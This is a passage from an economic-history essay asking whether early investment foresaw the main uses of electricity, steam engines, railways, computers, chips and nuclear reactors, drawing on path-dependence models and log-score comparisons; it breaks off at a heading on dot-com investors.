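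Electricity from utilities also became substantially cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, as they built larger stations and joined them into regional networks. According to Devine, the share of manufacturers' motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36 per cent in 1909 to 57 per cent in 1919. Small firms that could not afford their own generating plant could now use motors too.

The machines were a third obstacle. Toolmakers had designed lathes and presses to take power from a belt, so adding a motor improved them only slightly. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models to unit drive, and the engineer F. B. Duncan was calling for a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Much of the spending that made factory electricity valuable therefore went on buildings and machine tools, and would not appear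 in any account of investment in electricity.

It is harder to say how much of the 1920s surge was due to electricity. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 broad groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more output per unit of capital. But assembly lines and conveyors were spreading at the same time, and wages had risen because mass immigration from Europe had ended. By the early 1920s industrial workers earned 50 to 70 per cent more per hour, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work whatever powered their machines. A comparison across industries can't fully separate these causes, and the weak results that Ristuccia and Solomou found across five countries are a reason not to attribute the whole surge to electricity.

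British manufacturers' productivity growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, a much smaller jump than in the United States. Britain had been slow to build large regional power networks, but its factories then electrified quickly and roughly matched American ones by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright suggest that a follower country can skip much of the leader's trial and error. If so, early investment may be a better guide to later uses in a follower country than in the leader, because investors there can see what worked elsewhere, though the American scores do not test this.

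David and Wright also warn against using the dynamo as a timetable for computers. In their view, the history shows that a long delay doesn't prove a technology has failed, but not that a surge must eventually come.

Experts predicted how factories would use electric motors better than early spending did. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to replace other methods of driving nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have them. They were right about the use, but the timing was harder to predict, as it was with the laser. Giving each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, did not become the usual method until after the First World War.

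Predictions about who would benefit were less accurate. Wengenroth (1993) recounts in *How They Won the Market* that early electric drives could hardly compete with large steam engines on energy cost, so people looked for other reasons to want them. Some hoped that small motors would revive craft workshops and end the dominance of centralised industry. Small manufacturers did gain when utilities began to sell them power. But electric drive also made very large factories easier to build and run, and early adopters included General Electric and the Baldwin Locomotive Works.

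### Could power stations outlast their first use?

Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity in 1882, mainly for lighting. Customers needed light in the evening, so the generators were little used during the day. The company therefore encouraged customers to buy electric motors, which it could power in the daytime at little extra cost. By late 1886, about 250 motors designed by Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, were running in American cities. Within a few years, stations built for lighting could also power motors without being rebuilt.

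Street railway companies did something similar by selling light and power to the public. Ulmer's figures imply that they paid for about 11 per cent of the growth in electric power plant between 1902 and 1912. But once passengers moved to buses and cars, the companies' track had no other valuable traffic to carry.

Street railways were a single use of electricity, while electric light and power companies owned infrastructure that served many. Part of what overtook street railways after 1907 was therefore a collection of uses, including lighting and factory motors. Ulmer attributes some of the industry's later growth to household appliances such as stoves, refrigerators and dishwashers. Infrastructure was the better bet in the sense that someone investing in power stations in 1896 did not have to foresee these appliances. But because infrastructure can serve many uses, investment in it is a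 poor guide to which ones will matter.

Factories in the 1920s, however, ran on newer plant than the lighting stations of 1890. Ulmer assumed that electrical plant of that period lasted 17 years on average, so a station built in 1890 would have worn out or become obsolete by about 1907, when motors still supplied less than a quarter of factory power. Early stations also produced direct current, which engineers could not send far at reasonable cost. The cheap power that factories bought after 1914 came from steam turbines and long-distance alternating current, neither of which was part of the original investment. The early companies probably did carry over their customers and their experience of running a network.

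New uses also needed promotion. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them free. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to show customers how electric drive could raise their output. Devine notes that utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power, because few wanted to write off working equipment. Many of those firms saw early what motors could do, but much of their generating plant was a poor investment. As it aged, they often abandoned it for cheaper power from the utilities. By 1940 users owned only 13 per cent of the country's electrical plant by value, down from about 44 per cent in 1910.

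## Did investors in steam engines and railways foresee what they would be used for?

Steam took much longer than electricity to reach its main uses. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine by 1712, but the first public railway to use locomotives didn't open until 1825, and in 1830 water still powered as much British industry as steam did. Investors could therefore have misjudged the engine's main uses for more than a century.

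### The engine as a pump

In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted a pump rod. Each stroke cooled the cylinder and wasted fuel, so the engine was profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free, and at Cornish tin and copper mines, where the ore was valuable enough to cover the cost.

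The steam engine's first promoter, Thomas Savery, wanted it to do more than pump water, although Rosenberg used it as an example of an invention with a narrow purpose, which people long regarded as only a pump. Savery's 1698 patent, which also came to cover Newcomen's engine, was for raising water and for driving "all sorts of mill work". His machine could turn a mill only by pumping water onto a wheel, and some mill owners were still using Newcomen engines that way in the 1780s. Like the laser's early supporters, Savery named a major use long before anyone could build a machine that did it well.

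Investors still put their money into pumping. A syndicate took over Savery's patent and licensed about a hundred engines, mostly for mines, before the patent expired in 1733. Until the early 1770s nearly all buyers were mines or ironworks, and the ironworks used engines to top up the water that drove their furnace bellows. A few engines supplied towns with water. London had about ten in 1775, according to a history reproduced by The Hopkin Thomas Project.

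Nobody can turn these purchases into reliable shares of investment. Historians estimate that British engineers built about 2,500 engines in the eighteenth century. Satchell's *Steam Engines of England 1706-1803 GIS shapefile documentation* describes a dataset of 2,175 documented engines in England, with the industry and purpose of each where known. The dataset doesn't record what the engines cost. Counting engines gives a small one the same weight as a huge one, and Satchell warns that the recorded horsepower is often conjectural and generally not comparable between industries.

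### From mines to mills

Pumping needs only an up-and-down motion, whereas most machinery needs a shaft that turns steadily. James Watt's first improvement, a separate vessel for condensing the steam, saved fuel without changing the motion. His business partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, pressed him to make an engine that could turn a shaft. In the early 1780s Boulton told him that there was no other market like Cornwall's mines and that mills were their most promising market. By then another inventor, James Pickard, had patented a crank and flywheel for this purpose, so Watt devised gears to do the same job.

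Boulton also worked to create demand. The engines he and his partner installed at the Albion Mills, a large London flour mill, interested the city's brewers, and the partners' "horsepower" unit let factory owners compare an engine with other sources of power. They had built about 450 engines by 1800. As an investor, Boulton correctly foresaw the engine's use when nearly all existing demand was for something else, so a forecast based on the engines already at work would have missed it.

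The wider change was slow. The historian John Kanefsky estimated how much power British mines and factories drew from steam, water and wind:

| | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, thousand horsepower | 5 | 35 | 160 | 2,060 | 9,659 |
| Steam's share of the total | 6% | 21% | 47% | 90% | 98% |

Boulton and Watt did well from mines, which paid them a third of the value of the coal their engines saved. That is a far larger share of the benefit than the 2.2 per cent Nordhaus found for modern innovators. But their patent expired in 1800, when steam supplied only about a fifth of industrial power, so most of the later gains from factory steam went to other people. We can't tell from the engine records how those gains were divided among mill owners, workers and customers.

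### How far off was a forecast based on pumping?

By 1870, stationary engines worked mostly in manufacturing. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, revised Kanefsky's estimates upwards:

| Share of stationary steam power, 1870 | Kanefsky | Bottomley |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 68% | 75% |
| Coal and other mines | 27% | 17% |
| Grain mills | 1% | 5% |
| Utilities, farms and other | 4% | 3% |
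| Total, million horsepower | 2.1 | 3.3 |

A forecaster in 1770 might have given mines 90 per cent of future steam power and everything else 10 per cent. The 90 per cent is invented, but it fairly reflects who was buying engines. This forecast has a log score, where lower is better, of 1.70 using Kanefsky's figures for the outcome and 1.93 using Bottomley's. An even split scores 0.69. Early investment in steam was therefore a worse guide than early investment in electricity, though over a much longer period.

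Steam power for mining was a reasonable investment even though mining's share of the total was low. British coal mines alone had about 500,000 horsepower of steam in 1870, roughly eight times as much as all of England's engines had in 1800, even after allowing for a change in how engineers measured power. People who expected mines to need more pumping were right, and would have been wrong only if they had assumed that other uses would stay small.

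Bottomley's revision comes from a census of engines in Suffolk, a farming county with no mines. Earlier estimates relied on the Factory Returns, in which government inspectors recorded factories' power use. Bottomley found 66 engines in the county for 1850, while the Returns list three, all in silk mills, because the law then covered only textiles. For 1870, when the Returns covered most manufacturing, he found nearly three times the horsepower the inspectors reported. Flour mills, which the Returns excluded, used more steam than any other industry in the county.

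His national total is less certain than his Suffolk one because it assumes that inspectors missed manufacturing engines at the same rate everywhere. Suffolk was one of only eight English counties to claim a full return, so inspectors may have missed more elsewhere. But they had been visiting Lancashire's cotton mills since the 1830s and may have recorded the engines there well. Either way, manufacturing comes far ahead of mining.

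### When steam mattered, and how much

Economists often measure a technology's importance by its "social saving", the extra cost of doing the same work by the next-best method. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that replacing every British steam engine in 1800 with water or wind power would have cost only about 0.2 per cent of national income. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) found that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. He put the social saving from newly adopted stationary engines at 0.3 per cent of national income for 1830–50 and 1.2 per cent for 1850–70. In his account, steam realised its potential only when high-pressure engines, which burned less coal, spread after 1850.

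Bottomley objects that calculating a social saving means assuming there was a next-best method. A good vertical waterwheel of the period gave about 40 horsepower. From 1875, four pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower lifted London's sewage, and the rivers near the sewers could not have supplied nearly that much. The market town of Bury St Edmunds needed only about 8 horsepower to raise its drinking water, but its adviser said the local river had too little fall even for that. Bottomley cites work attributing up to 60 per cent of the decline in English urban death rates between 1861 and 1900 to spending on sanitation.

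Utilities had only about 1 per cent of stationary steam power in 1870. A forecaster who ranked uses by horsepower would have put clean water near the bottom, although it may have been among steam's most valuable uses. The objection is strong for sanitation and crowded industrial towns but weaker for country mills on a good river. Bottomley does not calculate a new figure for steam's contribution to growth.

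He also questions the timing, because steam power in Suffolk began doubling every six or seven years in the late 1830s, before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Coal was getting cheaper there because coastal shipping had improved, and Ipswich opened a large new dock in 1842. Investors in engines in 1800 would have had to foresee cheaper freight as well as better engines. On any of these accounts, someone who backed factory steam in Boulton's day was right about its use, but most of the benefit arrived several decades later.

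Steamships were slow to replace sailing ships for a different reason. Their supporters had chosen the right technology and the right use, but sailing ships kept improving. Rosenberg points out that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared. Labour-saving machinery cut the crews sailing ships needed by two-thirds, and steamships did not displace them until about 1900.

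### Railways for goods

Railways began as a way to move coal. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) describes how the Bridgewater Canal halved the price of coal in Manchester in the eighteenth century. In north-east England, the steep banks of the Tyne made it hard to move coal to the river, so mine owners used horse-drawn wagons on wooden rails. George Stephenson, who worked with engines at a colliery, built his first locomotive in 1814.

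The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 to carry coal, and its promoters expected to sell most of it locally. A rival mine owner had persuaded Parliament to cap the charge for carrying coal to ships at a halfpenny per ton per mile, which he thought would make that traffic unprofitable. Within a few years, coal for shipping was a large part of the line's business.

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, was the first to run all its traffic between two cities by steam. Merchants promoted it because they resented the cost and delay of sending cotton by canal. In their 1824 prospectus, they concentrated on goods and mentioned travellers too, but wrote that nobody could yet tell how large the passenger business would be. In 1831, the first full year, passengers brought in about two-thirds of the receipts.

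The mistake cost the shareholders very little. Passengers and cotton travelled on the same track, so the company mainly had to buy more coaches and build better stations. It paid dividends of around 9 per cent for most of the 1830s. The promoters correctly predicted that railways would matter, when they would matter, and how profitable their own would be. They misjudged only the balance between passengers and goods, and had admitted they knew little about it.

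Goods did eventually become the larger business. Passengers still provided about two-thirds of British railway receipts in the early 1840s, but goods overtook them in 1852 and earned about 55 per cent of the combined total by 1870. A forecaster who used the early 1840s division to predict 1870 would have scored 0.79, slightly worse than an even split. The merchants' view of what railways were for was wrong for the first twenty years and roughly right after that. (These are shares of revenue, because most railway spending served both kinds of traffic.)

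Early railway companies mostly wanted passengers who already travelled by stagecoach, and some gave poorer travellers open wagons or no service at all. In 1844 Parliament required new lines to run at least one cheap train a day with covered seats. British railways carried roughly 70 million passengers in 1850 and more than 300 million in 1870, and third class accounted for most of the growth.

### The Railway Mania

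The success of the first lines set off a burst of railway promotion in the mid-1830s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied both early British railway booms, describes this first boom as wildly speculative but successful. Construction cost far more than the promoters forecast, but traffic was also heavier than forecast, and the main lines out of London paid good dividends by the early 1840s.

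The next boom, the Railway Mania, was much larger. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of line and roughly £250 million of capital, more than half of it in 1846. Britain had only about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom began. Shareholders paid in instalments as construction went on, so spending did not peak until 1847, at about 7 per cent of national income. Share prices had peaked in 1845, and by 1850 they had fallen by about two-thirds.

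Companies built only about two-thirds of the authorised mileage, but that was still more than 6,000 miles, and the results can be compared with what investors hoped for. By 1850 British and Irish railways had raised about £240 million and were taking in £13 million a year. Running costs used up about half of this income, leaving a return of less than 3 per cent on the capital. The best early lines had paid close to 10 per cent. To earn that on the money already raised, the railways would have needed receipts of about £48 million a year. They did not reach that level until the early 1870s, by which time they had raised more than twice as much capital. The return in 1870 was still only a little over 4 per cent.

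Odlyzko argues that investors could have known better. Figures on existing traffic were available and reasonably trustworthy, and they showed that demand could not grow fast enough to fill all the new lines profitably. There were many critics at the time, but the most influential ones expected construction to drain the country of money and quickly cause a crash. When that didn't happen, investors stopped listening to them. Odlyzko's argument is about total demand. It was much harder to predict which lines would do badly, because a line's traffic depended partly on which of its rivals and neighbours got built.

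Some of the Mania's lines became very important. Parliament authorised the Great Northern Railway's route from London towards York in 1846, and much of it is still part of the main line between London and Edinburgh. Forecasts that Britain would need a national railway network, and that it would carry both people and goods, proved correct. Forecasts of when particular lines would become profitable were mostly wrong. Most of the benefit went to passengers and firms that shipped goods, who had a dense network long before shareholders earned much from it.

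### American railroads before 1873

Americans at first expected less of railways than the British did. Rosenberg notes that in the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railroads as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was too rough for canals. That forecast was soon out of date, as the American network grew from about 3,000 miles in 1840 to 30,000 in 1860 and 70,000 in 1873. Transport was already the main American use of steam before the Civil War.

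Historians still dispute how much this mattered. Robert Fogel estimated that in 1890 the United States could have replaced its railroads with canals and roads at a cost of about 5 per cent of national income. He concluded that no single innovation was vital to nineteenth-century growth. Yet 5 per cent is a large contribution for one technology, and several times what Crafts found for Britain's stationary engines. Critics also objected that some traffic had no practical alternative to rail, the same objection Bottomley makes about steam.

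Settlement and freight often followed the track. The Illinois Central received about 2.5 million acres of public land in the 1850s and recruited farmers to buy it, which gave the company land sales and future grain traffic. But the economic historian Albert Fishlow found that most Midwestern lines built before the Civil War went first to districts that already had enough people to make the lines profitable. Farmers had often moved there before the track arrived because they expected it to come.

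In the far West, companies did build before there was much traffic. Promoters of a line to the Pacific had argued since the 1840s that it would carry trade between Asia and Europe. The line opened in May 1869, and six months later the Suez Canal gave that trade a better route. Western railroads instead made their money carrying settlers, cattle, grain and ore. The Northern Pacific was meant to open another route, but its banker, Jay Cooke, ran out of money in September 1873, and his failure helped start a financial panic. The company did not finish the line until 1883, around the time settlers were pouring into Dakota.

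American promoters were thus right about the technology, partly right about the uses and often wrong about the date. It is hard to be more exact because many of their forecasts survive in documents written to sell shares or win land grants, and there is seldom a record of what the buyers believed. As for who gained, Fogel estimated that in the 1870s the Union Pacific, the eastern half of the first Pacific line, returned about 30 per cent a year on its construction cost to the country, but only about 12 per cent to the company. Farmers with only one railroad nearby kept less of the benefit than those who had a choice. Cave and colleagues link the railroads' control of such bottlenecks to collusion between companies, and then to the first effective antitrust laws.

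## Did government money predict the uses of computers, chips and reactors, or create them?

The Illinois Central made its own traffic forecast more likely to come true by recruiting farmers to settle beside its track. Early investment can likewise help a technology succeed. It pays for better designs and trains engineers, and large orders let manufacturers learn how to cut costs. If the technology later dominates, the early money may have caused its success even if no one foresaw it. The log score can't distinguish foresight from this effect, because it measures only how closely early shares match later ones.

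The problem is especially serious for government money, because a government can keep buying something at a price no private customer would pay. According to a BBVA OpenMind essay, defence made up nearly half of all American research and development spending in some years around 1960. Computers, chips and nuclear reactors all received a good deal of this money, with very different results.

### How a head start can decide the outcome

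Economists call the tendency of early choices to shape later ones "path dependence". It arises because what people have already built and learned becomes easier to extend. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how this can work in a simple model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer takes whichever is worth more to them when they arrive and never switches. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers and users learn from experience.

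Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer gets 10 from the one they prefer or 7.5 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier adoption of the one they choose. At first, all buyers follow their own taste. But once A is three adoptions ahead, even a buyer who prefers B does better with A, because the extra 3 outweighs the 2.5 they lose. Every later buyer then chooses A. B can win in the same way. On average, one technology captures the market after nine buyers, and someone who knew every buyer's preferences but not their order of arrival could only give A and B even odds.

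In general, if A needs a lead of u to win over people who prefer B, and B needs a lead of v to win over people who prefer A, then A takes the market with probability v/(u + v). A head start of g adoptions raises this to (v + g)/(u + v), up to a maximum of 1. In the example u and v are both 3, so a government that buys a few units of A before anyone else arrives has a large effect:

| Units of A the government buys first | Chance that A takes the market |
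|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 100% |

If the government buys three units, all the early and later money goes to A. The log score is zero, which is perfect. But the government could have chosen A by tossing a coin, and the score would have been the same if the coin had picked B.

An early lead decides the outcome only if adoption makes a technology better. Adoption can also make it worse, as when power companies run out of good sites for dams. Then neither of two competing technologies can get far ahead, the market ends up split about evenly, and the government's first purchases have almost no lasting effect. Arthur also points out that two technologies can share a market if the gains from learning eventually level off. An early lead is therefore most likely to decide the outcome when costs keep falling with experience for a long time.

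A later version of the model, in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), shows that expectations can strengthen the effect, since people may buy a technology because they expect others to. The winner may also be the worse technology. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, examines one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. B improves faster and would become the better choice after about thirty adoptions, but nobody wants to adopt it first.

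Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such mistakes last. If buyers knew the payoffs and expected enough others to join them, they would choose B. Someone who owned B could also sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the loss from later ones. Their example is home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, two years before rival VHS machines reached American shops, but VHS tapes could record for longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

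Their objection is strongest against the claim that markets get stuck with technologies people know to be inferior. It matters less to a forecaster. Early purchases can decide which of two technologies wins when both are good, or when nobody yet knows which is better. In both cases the purchases predict the outcome even if the buyers had no foresight. But a head start isn't always enough, as the video recorders show.

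### Computers

The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer finished in 1945, because it needed firing tables for artillery. For several years after that, most American money for computers came from the armed forces and other federal agencies, which wanted them for weapons design, code-breaking, air defence and the census. IBM's first large scientific computer, the 701 of 1952, was known inside the company as the Defense Calculator. But by 1954 General Electric was running a factory payroll on a computer, and IBM later built more than 10,000 of its 1401 model, announced in 1959, mostly for business customers.

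A forecast of the computer's uses based on 1950 spending would have ranked weapons and science well ahead of payrolls. Expert opinion was little better. Rosenberg reports that in 1949 people expected computers to be useful only for rapid calculation in a few scientific and data-processing settings, and that IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., rejected the idea of a large market.

Rosenberg thinks Watson's low estimate was reasonable for the machines of the day. ENIAC was more than 100 feet long and had 18,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube had a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting the day (an invented figure), all would survive on only about one day in six. Few companies would have wanted to run their accounts on such a machine. On this reading, Watson judged the existing computer correctly but failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable it would become.

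That explains much of the error, but probably not all of it. In 1953 Watson's son, who had succeeded him as president, told shareholders that IBM had expected five orders for the 701 from a sales trip and got eighteen. Like ENIAC, the 701 used vacuum tubes, but it was a much better machine. So IBM had underestimated demand even for a computer it was ready to sell.

Military money helped create the business computer. The BBVA OpenMind essay traces major advances in computer memory to defence research. One was magnetic-core memory, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for Whirlwind, a computer funded by the Navy and then the Air Force. Core memory became standard in commercial machines.

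But some people wanted business computers before there was much military money for them. ENIAC's chief designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, left their university in 1946 to start a computer company, and their early customers included an insurer and a market research firm. In Britain, the catering company J. Lyons built its own computer and was using it in 1951 to calculate the cost of its bakery products. Many IBM customers already kept their accounts on its punched-card machines. Government money probably brought business computing forward by some years, but businesses would probably have wanted computers eventually without it.

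### Chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and other components in one piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. Throughout the 1950s, the American armed services were looking for smaller, more reliable circuits because vacuum tubes were bulky and kept failing. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) describes the approaches they paid for. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy between 1950 and 1953 to shrink circuits and automate their assembly. The Army spent $26 million on its Micromodule Program, mostly at RCA. Both services also tried circuits made from thin films, while the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", which was meant to eliminate separate components.

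None of these programmes produced the chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version in 1959 that factories could mass-produce. The government funded neither effort, though Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind. A forecast that used each approach's share of military research money as its probability of winning would have given the chip a probability of zero, making the forecast's log score infinite.

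The government's purchases were a different matter. The economist John Tilton compiled figures for American chip shipments, estimating the government's part for the first three years. Richard Levin later used them in a history of the industry, and Slomovic reproduces them:

| | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shipments, $ million | 4 | 16 | 41 | 79 | 148 | 228 | 312 |
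| To the federal government, $ million | 4 | 15 | 35 | 57 | 78 | 98 | 115 |
| Government share | 100% | 94% | 85% | 72% | 53% | 43% | 37% |

Private buyers were sceptical of chips at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against them for its System/360 computers. Then in 1962 NASA chose chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile.

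Apollo is more famous than Minuteman as a customer, but it can't account for most of the government's spending on chips. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's purchases at 200,000 chips for $20 to $30 each. That comes to $4 million to $6 million, or about 4 to 5 per cent of what the government spent on chips from 1962 to 1965. Minuteman had overtaken Apollo by 1965. In April of that year, a division of North American Aviation ordered $16 million worth of chips, according to BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965). The order was probably for Minuteman, and equalled about a fifth of American shipments for the whole year.

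These orders helped lower chip prices. The government paid well for the first units, which made it worth building a production line. As output grew, manufacturers learned to make fewer defective chips. Progress payments gave them cash before delivery, and the military's practice of requiring a second supplier spread know-how between firms. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates the steep fall in costs to the period before 1964, when the government was buying nearly all the chips. In November 1965, Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* projected that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. The start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, but IBM did not follow until 1969.

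An early purchase can be a poor forecast of a technology's uses and still help to cause them. The government bought nearly all the chips in 1963, but five years later other customers were buying most of them. As a forecast of the 1968 division between government and other buyers, the 1963 division scores about 1.8, which is worse than the 0.69 for an even split. Yet those other customers could afford chips partly because the government had paid for the expensive early years. Video-game players later did something similar for AI by buying graphics chips. In Arthur's model, early adopters of a technology make it more attractive to everyone, including people with quite different purposes.

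The government's share of the credit for the chip industry is uncertain. Slomovic considers the argument that the government brought the industry forward by only a few years, since telephone exchanges and computers would eventually have needed something like the chip. She thinks new uses and better chips each prompted the other. Manufacturers might also have cut costs without military orders, but records of American purchases can't show how quickly.

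The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, which the Department of Defense began in 1979 to develop faster chips, gives a rough comparison with 1963. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. By 1988 only one military system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit cards with the new chips. Intel had refused to take part and was about to release a chip with more than a million transistors. Military buyers had also become much less important to manufacturers. The government's share of semiconductor purchases, including single transistors as well as chips, fell from 48 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1977. The BBVA OpenMind essay argues that military spending had its largest civilian effects when the military was a major buyer and wanted much the same things as civilian buyers. Both conditions held for chips in 1963 but had weakened considerably by 1979.

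### Reactors

Government buyers supported chips, which others then used for their own purposes, but military money had a stronger effect on the design of nuclear reactors. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France began with graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. In the early 1950s nobody knew which design would produce the cheapest electricity.

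The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine and cared much less about the cost of power. Its nuclear programme, led by Hyman Rickover, concentrated on light-water reactors, and the submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it put Rickover in charge, and his engineers adapted a light-water design intended for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

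In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan uses this history to illustrate theories like Arthur's. Light water came to dominate the market even though many thought other designs were better. Cowan attributes this largely to the Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both built naval reactors, sold light-water power stations to utilities at fixed prices in the 1960s, often at a loss, to establish themselves. Today more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors use light water.

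It is difficult to say whether the best design lost. Engineers had far more experience with light water than with any other design, so they were comparing its known faults with the hoped-for performance of the others. Those other designs later had mixed results. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, and Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors was finished years late and far over budget. But light water had a long lead by then, so these failures do not show how the designs would have compared with equal development. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well enough that the country kept building them and exported several.

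By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the Navy's choice may not have been a mistake, because the Navy needed submarines and got good ones. Any costs fell on electricity customers, whom Rickover's engineers had not originally been working for.

Early investment was therefore a very good guide to the type of reactor that utilities would buy, but a bad guide to how many they would buy. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had only 104. Construction costs had risen sharply, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and did not start again for about thirty years. Government money and the Navy's experience could make one kind of reactor cheaper than other kinds, but that did not guarantee it would be cheaper than coal.

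### Was defence money decisive?

The agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan argued that chips and computers fit a general pattern. In *The Role of the Public Sector in Technology Development* (2001), he concluded that government had played an important role in almost every American industry that became competitive worldwide. In *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008), he emphasized military research and purchasing.

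One of Ruttan's examples is much older than the computer. In the early nineteenth century, gunmakers filed each part by hand until it fitted its neighbours. The US Army wanted interchangeable parts so that soldiers could repair guns in the field without a skilled armourer, and its armouries developed machines to make such parts. British visitors tested whether the parts were interchangeable at Springfield, Massachusetts, in the 1850s. They chose ten muskets, each made in a different year, mixed up the parts and watched a workman reassemble the guns with only a screwdriver. Machinists who had worked in the gun factories took the methods to makers of sewing machines and bicycles, and Henry Ford's engineers later built on them to mass-produce cars. According to Ruttan, only the Army could have afforded the early costs.

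His theoretical argument comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who reasoned that private firms invest too little and too late in general-purpose technologies because other industries get much of the benefit. Public money can make up the shortfall. Military agencies are well placed to provide it because they will pay for performance long before a product is cheap enough for ordinary customers.

The argument is persuasive for chips and interchangeable parts, where the government bought early products that few others wanted. It's less convincing for general-purpose technologies as a whole. Mines and mills paid for most early steam engines, and private companies built most of America's street railways and early power stations. Even in electronics, Slomovic finds that almost none of the major semiconductor inventions came directly from military research projects. Bell Labs invented the transistor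 while looking for better telephone switches. Its managers feared that the military would classify the device, so they kept it from the armed services until a week before the public announcement.

Ruttan's sample also makes government look more effective than it was, because he began with industries in which the United States had succeeded and looked for public support in their past. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), which Ruttan names as an example of the view he opposes, Linda Cohen and Roger Noll started from government programmes instead. Their cases included a breeder reactor and a synthetic fuels programme, both costly and of little commercial value. According to the BBVA OpenMind essay, military demand for computer-controlled machine tools also hurt American manufacturers commercially. Still, one very large success could pay for many such failures.

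In 2008 Ruttan doubted that defence spending would produce another general-purpose technology in the near future. He did not expect private companies to take its place, because he thought their investors were too impatient. If AI counts as a general-purpose technology, the amount companies have since spent on it suggests he was too pessimistic about them.

### Telling foresight from causation

The best evidence of foresight would be a fair trial, in which several technologies received similar support and the one investors had favoured beforehand did best. Such trials are rare, but some cases come closer than others. The armed services gave several of the chip's rivals substantial early support, and the chip still beat them, so favouritism can't explain that success, even though military orders later helped the chip spread. Light-water reactors never faced a comparable test in the United States,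 so their dominance is much weaker evidence of their merits or of the judgement of the people who chose them.

When one country doesn't give a technology a fair trial, evidence from other countries may partly substitute for it. If countries with different early investments arrive at the same use, probably no single government's spending created that use. Business computing passes this test fairly well, since a British catering company reached it at about the same time as American firms and by a separate route. The test is weaker for reactors, because the American lead affected every other country's choices. When a French utility compared designs in 1969, American naval spending had helped to lower the prices it was considering.

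Investors' statements from before the results came in are also useful evidence. Boulton's prediction that mills would be the steam engine's best market is good evidence of foresight, even though he then worked to make it come true. NASA and the Air Force said they were buying chips for guidance computers. They were right about that use, but they deserve no credit for predicting the civilian uses that overtook it.

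A forecaster can sometimes use spending data without knowing whether government money predicted a technology's uses or created them. Government orders that make a technology cheaper may predict its growth well while they continue, whether or not the buyers foresaw its uses. Forecasts based on those orders become riskier when the orders slow down. By 1968 private customers were spending $197 million a year on American chips, so manufacturers could have lost a good part of their military business and still had a large market. Reactor makers had no such market to fall back on. Some of their early sales had depended on prices below cost, so those sales were poor evidence of what utilities would buy at full price.

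## Did dot-com investors fund the businesses that came to dominate the internet?

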